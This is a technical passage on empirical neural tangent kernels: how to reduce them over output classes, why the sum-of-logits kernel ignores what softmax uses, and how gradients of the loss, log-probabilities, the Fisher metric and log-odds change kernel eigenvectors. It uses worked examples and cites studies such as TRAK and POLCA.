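Suppose the kernel is an input kernel times a class matrix, $K(x,x')=k(x,x')\,B$, with the same $B$ for every pair of inputs. The kernel of class $c$ is then $B_{cc}k$, the trace is $(\sum_cB_{cc})k$, and the kernel for any direction $a$ is $(a^\top Ba)k$. Each is a number times $k$, so each has the same eigenvectors as $k$ unless that number is zero.

The flattened kernel gives the same input patterns. Let $v$ be an eigenvector of $k$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and $b$ an eigenvector of $B$ with eigenvalue $\beta$. Multiplying the flattened kernel by the pattern with entries $v(x)b_c$ gives

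$$\sum_{x'}\sum_{c'}k(x,x')B_{cc'}\,v(x')\,b_{c'}=\lambda\beta\,v(x)\,b_c .$$

So the pattern is an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\lambda\beta$. Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue can be misleading, however, because the top few may share the same input pattern. If $k$ has eigenvalues 10 and 1 and $B$ has 3 and 2, the flattened kernel has eigenvalues 30, 20, 3 and 2, and its first two eigenvectors differ only over classes. If two products are equal, a solver may also return a mixture of their patterns.

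### Why a sum over layers breaks the agreement

Lin derives the kernels of individual layers in a one-block transformer without layer normalisation. Let $r(x)$ be the final hidden state, so that the logits are $Ur(x)$, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the hidden activations of the feed-forward layer (MLP). A weight in row $j$ of the unembedding matrix $U$ affects only logit $j$, and its gradient is an entry of $r(x)$. The kernel for this matrix is therefore

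$$K^{U}(x,x')=\big(r(x)\cdot r(x')\big)\,I .$$

The MLP output matrix converts $\varphi(x)$ into a contribution to $r(x)$, which $U$ then turns into logits. Its kernel is

$$K^{\mathrm{out}}(x,x')=\big(\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x')\big)\,UU^\top .$$

Both kernels factorise, but their sum generally doesn't. For a unit direction $a$, the sum reduces to

$$k_a(x,x')=r(x)\cdot r(x')+\lVert U^\top a\rVert^2\,\varphi(x)\cdot\varphi(x') ,$$

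so the direction determines how much the MLP part counts.

Take two inputs, A and B, and three classes. Let the inner products of the hidden states and of the MLP activations be

$$G_r=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad G_\varphi=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and let the rows of $U$ be (2, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, 0).

| Reduction | Matrix | First eigenvector (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
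| Class 1 | $G_r+4G_\varphi$ | (0.99, 0.12) |
| Class 2 or 3 | $G_r+G_\varphi$ | (0.92, 0.38) |
| Trace | $3G_r+6G_\varphi$ | (0.97, 0.23) |
| Sum of logits | $G_r$ | (0.71, 0.71) |

The top mode of the class 1 kernel is concentrated almost entirely on input A, while the top mode of the sum-of-logits kernel is a shift common to both inputs. The flattened kernel has eigenvalues 20.1, 7.9, 3, 3, 1 and 1. In its first eigenvector, the class 1 logit moves in the opposite direction to the other two, almost entirely on A. The common shift has an eigenvalue of only 3 in the flattened kernel.

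Sometimes even a single layer doesn't factorise. Let $s(x)$ be the input to the MLP, $\varphi'_m(x)$ the slope of hidden unit $m$'s activation function, and $A$ the product of $U$ and the MLP output matrix. From Lin's gradients, the kernel for the MLP input matrix is

$$K_{ij}(x,x')=\big(s(x)\cdot s(x')\big)\sum_m A_{im}A_{jm}\,\varphi'_m(x)\,\varphi'_m(x') .$$

With ReLU activations, the slope is 1 when a unit is active and 0 otherwise, so a unit contributes only to pairs of inputs that both activate it. If class 1 relies on units that respond to animals and class 2 on units that respond to vehicles, class 1's kernel connects animal inputs and class 2's connects vehicle inputs. In deeper transformers, even the kernel for an MLP output matrix usually does not factorise, because later blocks process the MLP's output differently for each input.

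The layers also contribute unequally to the full kernel. In Lin's small transformer without layer normalisation, eigenvalues differed by orders of magnitude between layers, so the layer with the largest eigenvalues dominated. Analysing layers separately avoids this, but still requires choosing a class reduction.

### The one direction that softmax ignores

The sum-of-logits kernel measures how the mean logit responds to the weights. Since the sum divided by $\sqrt C$ is $\sqrt C\,\bar z$, the kernel is

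$$k_{\mathrm{sum}}(x,x')=C\,\nabla_w\bar z(x)\cdot\nabla_w\bar z(x') .$$

But this is exactly the direction that softmax ignores. If we centre the outputs over classes with the projection $P$, the kernel becomes $PKP$. Because $P\mathbf 1=0$,

$$\frac1C\,\mathbf 1^\top PK(x,x')P\,\mathbf 1=0$$

for every pair of inputs, whatever the network or its training. Every eigenvalue of the centred sum-of-logits kernel is therefore zero.

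Networks that make identical predictions can also have very different sum-of-logits kernels. If $\mu$ is the mean row of $U$, the factor multiplying $\varphi\cdot\varphi'$ is $C\lVert\mu\rVert^2$. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk measured a mean row of length 2.14 under Adam, which gives a factor of about 229,000 with 50,000 tokens. Subtracting $\mu$ from every row of $U$ would reduce this factor to zero and need not change any prediction.

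The trace contains the same shift, but as only one of $C$ directions:

$$\mathrm{tr}\,K=\mathrm{tr}(PKP)+\frac1C\mathbf 1^\top K\mathbf 1 .$$

The trace over centred outputs is therefore the ordinary trace minus the sum-of-logits kernel. In the example, this leaves $2G_r+6G_\varphi$, whose first eigenvector is (0.99, 0.16). For a two-class classifier, centring leaves only the difference between the two logits, so no further reduction is needed.

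This objection applies to outputs that pass through softmax. Squared error on the raw outputs penalises a shift common to all outputs like any other error, so the sum of outputs is part of what the network learns.

### The defence from very wide networks

A sum-of-logits kernel can still have the right input eigenvectors if all class directions are equivalent. Mohamadi and colleagues prove that this is approximately true for wide, fully connected ReLU networks with random weights. Their argument uses the layer decomposition

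$$K(x,x')=U\,K_r(x,x')\,U^\top+\big(r(x)\cdot r(x')\big)I ,$$

where $K_r(x,x')$ is the block of gradient inner products for the $n$ entries of the final hidden state instead of the logits. The second term is the same in every unit direction. In the first, an off-diagonal entry is $u_i^\top K_r u_j$ for two independent random rows of $U$. It averages zero, while every diagonal entry has the same average, $\mathrm{tr}(K_r)/n$, if the entries of $U$ have variance $1/n$.

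For example, if $K_r$ is the identity matrix, the diagonal entries of the first term are 1, give or take about $\sqrt{2/n}$, and the off-diagonal entries are typically about $1/\sqrt n$ in size. At width 100 these two quantities are 0.14 and 0.10, and at width 10,000 they are ten times smaller. The full theorem bounds the relative difference between $K(x,x')$ and $k_{\mathrm{sum}}(x,x')I$ by a constant times $1/\sqrt n$, with high probability.

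With Gaussian weights, the sum of logits divided by $\sqrt C$ has the same distribution as any single logit. The input patterns of the sum-of-logits kernel therefore approximate those of the logit directions that affect softmax, so the kernel can be useful even though softmax doesn't depend on the sum.

For one input, the diagonal entries of the first term vary between classes by about $\sqrt2\,\lVert K_r\rVert_F/\mathrm{tr}(K_r)$ relative to their mean. If a single direction in hidden space dominates $K_r$, this ratio is close to 1.4 at any width, so large width alone doesn't make the entries nearly equal.

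The infinite-width approximation can also fail after long training. *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems* (Yu, Tian and Chen, 2025) proves that under cross-entropy loss, the eNTK of a network of any finite width eventually moves away from the infinite-width kernel. The proof covers two-class problems with a single output, so it doesn't show how the relation between outputs changes.

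*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (2025) uses the approximation in a setting close to that of the proof, computing the kernel from one randomly initialised output. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) cites the theorem but applies a rescaled sum-of-logits kernel to pretrained language models, which the theorem doesn't cover. These models' predictions also don't depend on the sum of the logits.

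### What happens in trained networks

Mohamadi and colleagues compared the full and sum-of-logits kernels on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images during 200 epochs of training, using four architectures at several widths. The kernels were most similar in wide networks at initialisation. Their overall size, largest eigenvalue and condition number (the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue) diverged during training. Mohamadi and colleagues say that most practical networks are very far from having the diagonal class structure that the approximation assumes.

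Yet kernel regression with the two kernels gave increasingly similar predictions on 500 test images, and after 50 epochs the difference had almost vanished. The smaller kernel had higher test accuracy in nearly every case, perhaps because its simpler form acts as regularisation. Mohamadi and colleagues do not explain why the predictions converge.

Kernels that give similar regression predictions can have different eigenvectors. Suppose the training inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the kernels are $x_1x_1'+4x_2x_2'$ and $4x_1x_1'+x_2x_2'$. The kernel matrices are diagonal, with entries (1, 4) and (4, 1) respectively, so the leading eigenvector switches from the second input to the first. But both kernels predict $x_1y_1+x_2y_2$ for every new input, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the training targets.

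Shan and Bordelon (2021) tested more directly whether the kernel factorises in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*. They measured how well each class's kernel aligned with the labels of every class, using the formula that Lim and colleagues call availability. They then divided each value by the average alignment of all the class kernels with those labels. If the kernel factorised, every ratio would be exactly 1, because alignment doesn't depend on a kernel's overall scale. In a two-layer network of width 500 trained on handwritten digits, the ratios were higher when the kernel and the labels belonged to the same class. A convolutional network trained on two CIFAR-10 classes showed the same pattern.

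Shan and Bordelon call it kernel specialisation when each class kernel aligns with its own labels. Specialisation must come from the weights before the output layer, because the layer decomposition shows that the output layer contributes the same kernel to every class. It can't be detected from the trace, which may align with all the labels either because the class kernels are specialised or because every class kernel aligns with all of the labels.

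Some theoretical work nevertheless assumes a factorised kernel. *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse* (Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues, 2023) sets $K(x,x')$ to the identity matrix times a number that depends only on whether the two inputs are the same, different but in the same class, or in different classes. With ten classes of 12 images and values of 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the eigenvalue is 17.3 for a shift common to all images, 5.3 for differences between class averages, and 0.5 for differences within a class. Under squared error, the network would reduce these three kinds of error in that order. The kernel trace of a ResNet trained on handwritten digits had approximately this block pattern, but the assumption excludes the specialisation that Shan and Bordelon found.

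### Comparing the reductions as substitutes for a network

In *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared several reductions by how well they could imitate a trained network. For each kernel, they fitted a linear classifier that predicts from an input's kernel values with all the training inputs. They then ranked the test inputs by the probability the network assigned to the correct class, ranked them again by the classifier's probability, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

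To save time, they also used random projections to compress each gradient from one number per weight to 10,240 numbers. These projections act on the weights, unlike the random class directions above, so the analyst still has to choose how to reduce over classes.

| Network and test data | Trace | Trace, compressed | Sum of logits, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.776 | 0.737 | 0.407 |
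| BERT-base, sentence grammaticality | 0.809 | 0.800 | 0.72 |
| 21-layer network, ordinary images | 0.643 | 0.565 | 0.554 |
| 21-layer network, altered images | 0.569 | 0.418 | 0.665 |

The two compressed columns give the fairest comparison between trace and sum, since Engel and colleagues didn't test an uncompressed sum-of-logits kernel. The trace was far better for ResNet-18, though this result comes from one trained network. In the last two rows, a tenth of the training images had a yellow square and a false label, but here the sum of logits did better than the trace on test images with the square.

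For ResNet-18, all three substitutes were within 0.3 percentage points of the network's accuracy, so test accuracy would not have revealed the large difference. The grammaticality task has two classes, so predictions depend only on the difference between the logits, yet the kernel of the sum of the logits reached 0.72. The part of the kernel that comes from the output weights is the same in every class direction, which may explain much of this.

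All the kernels in the table are normalised by dividing each entry by $\sqrt{k(x,x)\,k(x',x')}$. Without this step, the trace scored only 0.658 on ResNet-18. Normalisation also changes the eigenvectors, because it is equivalent to weighting each input in proportion to $1/k(x,x)$ in the symmetric eigenproblem from the section on input distributions, so inputs with large gradients count for less.

Computing the trace for ResNet-18 took 389 hours, compared with 1.12 hours for the compressed trace and 7.4 minutes for the compressed sum. Engel and colleagues recommend the compressed trace when there are few outputs, and say that the compressed sum may be the only practical option when there are many. Using a random class direction whose entries sum to zero also requires just one gradient per input. For a softmax model, this has the advantage of measuring something that can affect the predictions.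 Averaging over several such directions estimates the centred trace.

### Language-model eigenvectors without vocabulary-sized objects

The flattened kernel keeps the class patterns, but its size makes it hard to use directly for a language model. Lin used 1,024 text windows and Gemma-3-270M, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, so each eigenvector of the output kernel has about 268 million entries. Because the logits are a linear function of the final hidden state, which has only 640 entries, Lin finds the output eigenvectors from gradients of the hidden state.

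Let $K_r$ now denote the full hidden-state kernel over all inputs, which has side $Nd$ for a hidden state with $d$ entries. Let $\mathcal U$ be the matrix that applies $U$ to every input separately. For weights before the unembedding, the chain rule gives

$$K_{\mathrm{out}}=\mathcal U K_r\,\mathcal U^\top .$$

Define $S=\mathcal U^\top\mathcal U$, which repeats the $d\times d$ matrix $U^\top U$ once per input, and

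$$\tilde K=S^{1/2}K_rS^{1/2},\qquad \Pi=\mathcal U S^{-1/2}.$$

Then $\Pi^\top\Pi=I$ and $K_{\mathrm{out}}=\Pi\tilde K\Pi^\top$. If $\tilde Kq=\lambda q$, it follows that

$$K_{\mathrm{out}}(\Pi q)=\Pi\tilde K\,\Pi^\top\Pi q=\lambda\,\Pi q .$$

Every eigenvector $q$ of the smaller matrix therefore gives an output eigenvector $\Pi q$ with the same eigenvalue. All other eigenvalues of $K_{\mathrm{out}}$ are zero. For Gemma, $q$ has 655,360 entries, about 410 times fewer than $\Pi q$. The identity holds only if $r$ is the vector immediately before the unembedding, after any final normalisation, and the logits are linear in $r$. A soft cap would therefore need an additional factor for each input.

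Even $\tilde K$ would take about 1.7 terabytes at four bytes per entry. Lin therefore uses Lanczos iteration, which needs only products of the kernel with vectors. It starts from a random vector, multiplies it by the kernel, removes the part along the earlier vectors, and repeats. These vectors define a small matrix whose eigenvectors give approximations to the kernel's leading eigenvectors. Repeated multiplication increases components with large eigenvalues the most. For instance, five multiplications scale a component with eigenvalue 10 by 32 times as much as one with eigenvalue 5.

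Each product has the form $Kv=J(J^\top v)$, where $J$ is the matrix of output gradients. Automatic differentiation can compute $J^\top v$ and then multiply by $J$ without storing $J$, and it can process the inputs in batches. Lin takes $2k$ steps to approximate the top $k$ eigenvectors, so the 25 eigenvectors computed for each of Gemma's layers need 50 steps. Closely spaced eigenvalues may require more steps. In exact arithmetic, a run from a single starting vector yields only one eigenvector for each repeated eigenvalue. This affects factorised kernels with an identity class matrix, because their eigenvalues repeat across classes.

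Each eigenvector $q$ still has 640 numbers per input. To reduce these to one, Lin arranges $q$ as a table with one row per input and takes its leading singular component, which accounted for most of each eigenvector. If the kernel factorised and had distinct eigenvalues, this component would account for all of $q$. The remainder therefore shows how much an eigenvector's class pattern varies between inputs.

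Lin's formula uses the uncentred matrix $U^\top U$, so its eigenvectors can include common shifts of all the logits. To remove them, replace $U$ by $PU$. The small matrix becomes

$$U^\top PU=U^\top U-C\mu\mu^\top ,$$

and the rest of the calculation stays the same, with a pseudoinverse if the subtraction makes the matrix singular. If the mean row is 82% as long as a typical row, as Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found under Adam, and the rows have similar lengths, this removes about two thirds of the trace of $U^\top U$. The leading eigenvectors could then change considerably, in their input patterns as well as their class patterns. If the mean row is short, centring will usually change little. The effect on Gemma therefore depends on its unembedding matrix.

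Subtracting the mean row of $U$ isn't enough if the kernel also includes the unembedding weights. They contribute $(r\cdot r')I$, so small changes to them can still raise every logit together. Centring the outputs replaces this term with $(r\cdot r')P$. In the three-class example, the rows of $U$ already average zero, but centring the outputs still changes the flattened eigenvalues from 20.1, 7.9, 3, 3, 1 and 1 to 20.1, 7.9, 3, 1, 0 and 0.

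## What changes when gradients of the loss replace gradients of the output?

Many analyses use gradients of the loss instead of the logits. The loss is one number per input, so its gradients give an $N\times N$ kernel without an explicit reduction over classes. The loss gradient still combines the classes, weighting them by the network's current prediction error, which differs between inputs and shrinks as training succeeds.

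Write $e(x)=p(x)-y(x)$ for the error vector, the derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logits. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_wL(x)=\sum_c e_c(x)\,\nabla_wz_c(x),$$

so the inner product of two loss gradients is

$$K^{L}(x,x')=e(x)^\top K(x,x')\,e(x').$$

The loss-gradient kernel $K^L$ is the logit eNTK with each side multiplied by that input's error vector $e$. Because the entries of $e$ sum to zero, centring the logits over classes leaves $K^L$ unchanged. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on $x'$ lowers the loss on $x$ by about $\eta K^{L}(x,x')$.

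### How well-fitted inputs disappear

To apply this to the toy run, we need a kernel $K(x,x')$. We set it to the identity matrix over classes when an input is paired with itself, and to 0.5 times that matrix when A is paired with B. We keep the kernel fixed at all three checkpoints and assume that A and B have the same correct class.

| Checkpoint | Squared error, A | Squared error, B | First eigenvector of $K^L$ (A, B) |
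|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.667 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 2 | 0.0123 | 0.667 | (0.07, 1.00) |
| 3 | 0.0000365 | 0.0681 | (0.01, 1.00) |

The first input pattern of the logit kernel is (0.71, 0.71) throughout, an equal shift for both inputs. The loss-gradient kernel starts with the same pattern, but from checkpoint 2 its leading mode is almost entirely B. By checkpoint 3, the squared error on B is about 1,900 times that on A, and A accounts for only 0.01% of the eigenvector's sum of squared entries. Only the errors changed, but an analyst could wrongly conclude that the network had stopped treating A and B alike.

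The labels also affect the modes. If A and B have different correct classes, their error vectors point in partly opposite directions, and the entry connecting them at checkpoint 1 changes from 0.33 to −0.17. The leading mode is then (0.71, −0.71), a contrast between the inputs, even though the logit kernel is unchanged. A step that lowers the loss on A now raises the loss on B, because it raises the logit of the wrong class on B.

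The loss-gradient kernel shows which inputs are driving training at a given moment. Input A barely changes the weights at checkpoint 3, and the kernel correctly reflects that. But the kernel is a poor guide to what the network has already learned, since a well-learned input has almost no loss gradient.

### Gradients of log-probabilities

Log-probability gradients keep one output for each class. Since $\log p_c=z_c-\log Z$, the derivatives of the log-probabilities with respect to the logits form the matrix

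$$R(x)=I-\mathbf 1\,p(x)^\top,$$

and the kernel is $R(x)\,K(x,x')\,R(x')^\top$. Because $R\mathbf 1=0$, it ignores a common shift of the logits. Centring these log-probabilities over classes gives $PKP$, the kernel of the class-centred logits.

The row of $R$ for the correct class is $-e^\top$. The loss-gradient kernel therefore consists of one entry from each $C\times C$ block of the log-probability kernel, the entry that pairs the correct classes of the two inputs. The other entries involve wrong classes and can be large even when the loss gradient is tiny. On A at checkpoint 3, the squared length of the row of $R$ is 0.00004 for the correct class and 1.99 for each wrong class.

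The same matrices describe how one training step affects another input. A small gradient step on $x'$ changes the log-probabilities on $x$ by

$$\Delta\log p(x)\approx-\eta\,R(x)\,K(x,x')\,e(x').$$

The error on $x'$ scales the update, the eNTK determines how that update changes the logits on $x$, and $R(x)$ converts the change in logits into a change in log-probabilities. This decomposition helps track fine-tuning, where training on one response can change the probabilities of many others.

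In the toy run at checkpoint 3, a step on B raises the log-probability of A's correct class by $0.0008\eta$ but lowers that of each wrong class by $0.159\eta$. A step on A raises the log-probability of B's correct class by the same $0.0008\eta$ and lowers that of each wrong class by $0.003\eta$. The loss-gradient kernel is symmetric and contains only the shared value, 0.0008, so it doesn't show the larger effect on the wrong classes or how much that effect differs between a step on A and a step on B.

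### Gradients under the Fisher metric

The Fisher metric, $M=\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top$, can be written as

$$M=R^\top\mathrm{diag}(p)\,R ,$$

so to build the matching kernel, we multiply each log-probability gradient by $\sqrt{p_c}$. The result is the gradient of $2\sqrt{p_c}$. A kernel under the Fisher metric is therefore the natural partner of trajectory PCA on square roots of probabilities.

$M$ is also the average of $ee^\top$ when the label is drawn at random from the network's own prediction. On A at checkpoint 3, such a label would be wrong 0.5% of the time, with a squared error of nearly 2 in those cases. The average squared error is therefore 0.0098, about 270 times the squared error for the actual label. An input with an uncertain prediction thus still contributes to the Fisher kernel, even when the network's top prediction is right.

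The next table compares the kernels at checkpoint 3, using the trace over classes wherever there are several outputs.

| Gradient of | Diagonal entry, A | Diagonal entry, B | First eigenvector (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-centred logits | 2 | 2 | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Log-probabilities | 3.97 | 2.93 | (0.81, 0.59) |
| $2\sqrt{p_c}$ (Fisher) | 0.0098 | 0.358 | (0.08, 1.00) |
| Loss | 0.0000365 | 0.0681 | (0.01, 1.00) |

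Gradients of the log-probabilities give A slightly more weight than B, whereas gradients of the loss give B more. The Fisher kernel gives B 36 times as much weight as A, a far smaller ratio than under the loss kernel. For confident predictions, the Fisher kernel's diagonal entry shrinks in proportion to the probability of error, while the loss kernel's shrinks with the square of that probability. Gradients of the raw probabilities produce a kernel with $M$ on both sides of $K$, which gives B about 1,200 times as much weight as A.

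### Scaling every gradient to the same length

A simple way to keep well-predicted inputs is to divide each loss gradient by its length. Michaud, Liu and colleagues did this in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) to look for separate skills in a language model. They computed the loss gradient for 10,000 tokens, scaled each one to length 1, converted the angles between them into similarities, and grouped the tokens by spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors derived from a similarity matrix.

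The scaling was essential because without it, the least certain predictions in the evaluation set would have dominated. The set contained only tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, but even among these, the squared error on a token with a loss of 0.1 is roughly 9,000 times that on a token with a loss of 0.001.

When the tokens were split into 400 clusters, many of the clusters were coherent. One contained tokens that continued a numerical sequence, so it included many different numbers. Most clusters, however, consisted of predictions of the same token. Michaud and colleagues inspected these and usually found a coherent reason for the grouping beyond the shared token. They describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable.

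The error vectors help produce clusters with a shared answer. For the unembedding matrix, the loss-gradient kernel is the inner product of two hidden states times $e(x)\cdot e(x')$. The second factor is positive for two predictions of the same token and usually close to zero or negative for predictions of different tokens. Scaling a gradient changes its length but doesn't remove this dependence on the answer. In the toy run, scaling restores the mode (0.71, 0.71) if A and B have the same correct class, but gives (0.71, −0.71) if they don't.

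Scaling also removes differences that an analyst may want to keep, because an input whose outputs barely respond to the weights counts as much as one whose outputs respond strongly. Rounding error can also dominate the scaled gradient. In single precision, a probability within about $3\times10^{-8}$ of 1 rounds to exactly 1, which happens in the toy run once the correct-class logit passes 18. The computed error on the correct class is then zero, and scaling can magnify whatever rounding error remains in the gradient.

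### Log-odds as the output

Log-odds remove the shrinking error without forcing every gradient to the same length. The log-odds of the correct class are

$$f=\log\frac{p_y}{1-p_y}=z_y-\log\sum_{k\ne y}e^{z_k}.$$

The second form avoids the rounding problem when computed from the logits. The derivative of $f$ is 1 for the correct logit and $-p_k/(1-p_y)$ for each wrong one. These derivatives sum to zero, so adding the same constant to every logit leaves $f$ unchanged. The sum of their squares lies between 1 and 2, however confident the network is. In the toy run, this sum is 1.5 for both inputs and the kernel's first eigenvector is (0.71, 0.71) at every checkpoint.

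The loss is $\log(1+e^{-f})$, where $f$ is the log-odds of the correct class, so its gradient is the log-odds gradient multiplied by $-(1-p_y)$. Dividing the loss gradient by the probability of error, $1-p_y$, would therefore give the same kernel as the log-odds gradient. The log-odds still depend on the label, though, and compare the correct class with a weighted mixture of the others. A change that only moves probability between wrong classes can leave the log-odds unchanged, just as it leaves the loss unchanged.

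Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, used log-odds for data attribution, which estimates how each training example affected a prediction. They treat the log-odds as a linear function of the weights near the end of training, which turns the network into a logistic regression whose inputs are gradients. If $\phi(x)$ is the log-odds gradient after random compression, and the rows of $\Phi$ are these gradients for the training set, the basic score of training example $x_i$ for a prediction on $x$ is

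$$\phi(x)^\top(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\phi(x_i)\,(1-p_i),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of the correct class on $x_i$. The error appears on the training side only. This matches the formula for a single step, in which an example with little error pushes the weights very little, while the input that receives the push may be well fitted or not.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues retrained networks on random halves of the training set and measured how well the scores predicted the ranking of the resulting outputs. On a two-class image task, the average rank correlation was 0.499. It fell to 0.391 without the factor $1-p_i$, and to 0.056 without the inverse matrix. So the error carries information about influence, provided that it is applied to the training examples. The inverse matrix is less suitable for finding modes, because over the training set $\Phi(\Phi^\top\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^\top$ has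 only eigenvalues of 0 and 1, so modes that share an eigenvalue can't be ranked.

### Has anyone compared the output functions?

Park and colleagues argue that the loss is a poor output to approximate linearly because it is a highly nonlinear function of the log-odds. They cite earlier theoretical and empirical work that supports using log-odds, but their own ablations vary other parts of the method.

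*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) comes closer to a direct comparison. It uses gradients to find the training passages that support a given fact, and scores the results by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if a supporting passage always ranks first and 0.5 if the highest-ranked one is always second. The scores were nearly the same for gradients of the loss (0.295), the log-odds (0.293) and the correct token's logit (0.288).

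The researchers multiplied each token's output gradient by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. For log-odds, the chain rule turns this product back into the loss gradient, so the log-odds and loss-gradient methods should agree apart from numerical differences. Only the logit method differs, because its gradient leaves out the competing tokens and can include a shift common to the whole vocabulary. It did slightly worse. These results therefore don't show that the choice of output is unimportant.

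In the same experiments, the score dropped from 0.122 to 0.001 when the researchers weighted a whole passage by its average error instead of weighting each token separately. This is probably partly because easy tokens then contributed log-odds gradients at full strength and outweighed the few tokens that stated the fact. Normalisation has the same problem. A passage's loss gradient is a sum over its tokens, so scaling the sum to length 1 doesn't restore the contribution of well-predicted tokens. An analyst who wants modes over tokens has to compute and scale a separate gradient for each token.

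### Splitting the loss by direction in weight space

A kernel at one checkpoint shows which inputs are related at that moment. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2026), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, use loss gradients to follow such relations over a whole run. Their method, POLCA, starts from a set of perpendicular directions in weight space. For each input $x$ and unit direction $b$, the loss change due to movement along $b$ between two checkpoints is approximately

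$$\big(b\cdot\nabla_wL(x)\big)\,\big(b\cdot(w_{t+1}-w_t)\big).$$

Adding up these changes over time gives one loss curve for each input and direction. Clustering the curves separately for each direction groups inputs whose losses changed together, so an input can belong to different groups in different directions.

The directions come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. At successive checkpoints, the method adds the direction of greatest curvature that is perpendicular to those already chosen. It also adds a second-order correction to the formula, but this made little difference. The appendix gives an average cosine similarity of 0.0005 and a distance of 0.99987 between the versions with and without the correction, but describes them as very similar, so the numbers are probably swapped.

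Under plain gradient descent, summing the formula over a complete set of directions gives $-\eta\sum_{x'}K^{L}(x,x')$, so POLCA splits the row sums of the loss-gradient kernel by direction. Each part still contains the kernel's factor $e(x)$, so once the network predicts a token confidently, that token's curves flatten in every direction, even if its logits continue to change.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first trained a three-layer transformer with 9 million weights to add three-digit numbers. They followed 5,000 output digits along 50 directions. Clustering the ordinary loss curves roughly separated the digits by position but not by whether the sum required a carry. The table shows the largest share of carries in any cluster and the share of clusters with a "hidden breakthrough". A hidden breakthrough is a sharp bend after step 1,000, when the overall loss is already flat.

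| Curves clustered | Largest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Change in loss | 0.524 | 0 |
| Loss change along single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA, Hessian directions | 0.973 | 0.355 |

The carry comparison favours methods that use many directions. Clustering the loss gives one set of groups, whereas POLCA gives a set for each direction and the table reports the best group from any of them. Random directions reached 0.902, so much of the improvement doesn't depend on the Hessian. The late bends do depend on the Hessian, since they almost disappeared with random directions. As printed, the formula for locating a breakthrough finds where a falling curve levels off, not where it starts to fall. It also sets no minimum size for a bend, so it can select one in a curve that hardly changed.

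The second experiment used a 40-million-weight model trained on English Wikipedia, with 12,600 tokens and 30 directions. The researchers dropped four directions along which the average loss rose. Of the remaining 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster they could describe with at most two part-of-speech tags. These clusters included commas after a parenthetical phrase and nouns in apposition, as in "diaeresis, a type of diacritic". Clustering the ordinary losses gave only two groups, one of padding tokens and one of continuations of a noun.

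Along one direction, the loss on appositive phrases fell while the loss on similar phrases that were not appositive rose, and at other times the reverse happened. These changes can nearly cancel out, so an ordinary loss curve may not reveal them. The evidence that the clusters are distinct skills is weaker. The researchers refined the labels by hand from the ten examples nearest each cluster's centre, and repeated newlines formed a cluster in at least three directions. The significance of finding 22 directions also depends on how often a random group of tokens would fit such a simple label.

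### Comparing kernels from different checkpoints

Replacing loss gradients with logit gradients removes the shrinking error, but the logit eNTK still drifts from the infinite-width kernel, as Yu and colleagues proved for two-class problems. Their theorem covers fully connected and residual ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Let $\lambda_0$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width kernel on $n$ training inputs. For some pair of inputs, the largest difference between the eNTK and that kernel during training is at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$, whatever the network's width.

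The proof is by contradiction. If the eNTK stayed closer than this, its smallest eigenvalue would remain at least $\lambda_0/2$, and training would drive every error to zero. Under cross-entropy, zero error requires infinite logits, so some last-layer weights or activations would have to grow without limit. The kernel contains squares of these quantities, so it would grow too, contradicting the assumption. With squared error, the outputs can stop at finite targets, so the argument doesn't apply.

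The guaranteed difference is very small, only $5\times10^{-7}$ with $\lambda_0=1$ and 1,000 training inputs. So although the theorem rules out a fixed kernel throughout training, it doesn't show that the kernel changes much by any particular checkpoint. In the experiments, the eNTK visibly kept growing in a network of width 2,000 trained on six points, and at three selected points in a network of width 500 trained for 100,000 epochs to tell odd digits from even ones. It is still unknown whether the eNTK grows to infinity.

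The logit and loss kernels can move in opposite directions. For example, let a network have a single output $f=ab$ with equal weights $a=b$, and let a larger $f$ favour the correct class. The logit kernel (the eNTK) is then $a^2+b^2=2f$. As $f$ rises from 2 to 6, the logit kernel grows from 4 to 12, while the loss kernel falls by a factor of about 775. Neither change means that the network has begun to relate its inputs differently.

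When comparing checkpoints, it is therefore better to divide each kernel by its trace or Frobenius norm and compare the resulting matrices or eigenvectors. This removes growth common to all inputs, but not faster growth on some inputs than others. It also doesn't make the loss-gradient kernel reliable for this comparison. In the toy run, the logit kernel never changes, but the cosine similarity between the loss-gradient kernels at checkpoints 1 and 3 is only 0.64.

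To find the source of a difference, one can combine the logit kernel from checkpoint $t$ with the errors from checkpoint $s$:

$$e_s(x)^\top K_t(x,x')\,e_s(x').$$

If a mode changes when $s$ changes and $t$ stays fixed, the cause is a change in the network's errors. If it changes when $t$ changes and $s$ stays fixed, the cause is a change in how the outputs depend on the weights.

### Choosing a gradient

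| Question | Gradient to use | Gradients per input |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are driving training now? | Loss, without scaling | 1 |
| Which correct predictions depend on the same weights, including those already learned? | Log-odds | 1 |
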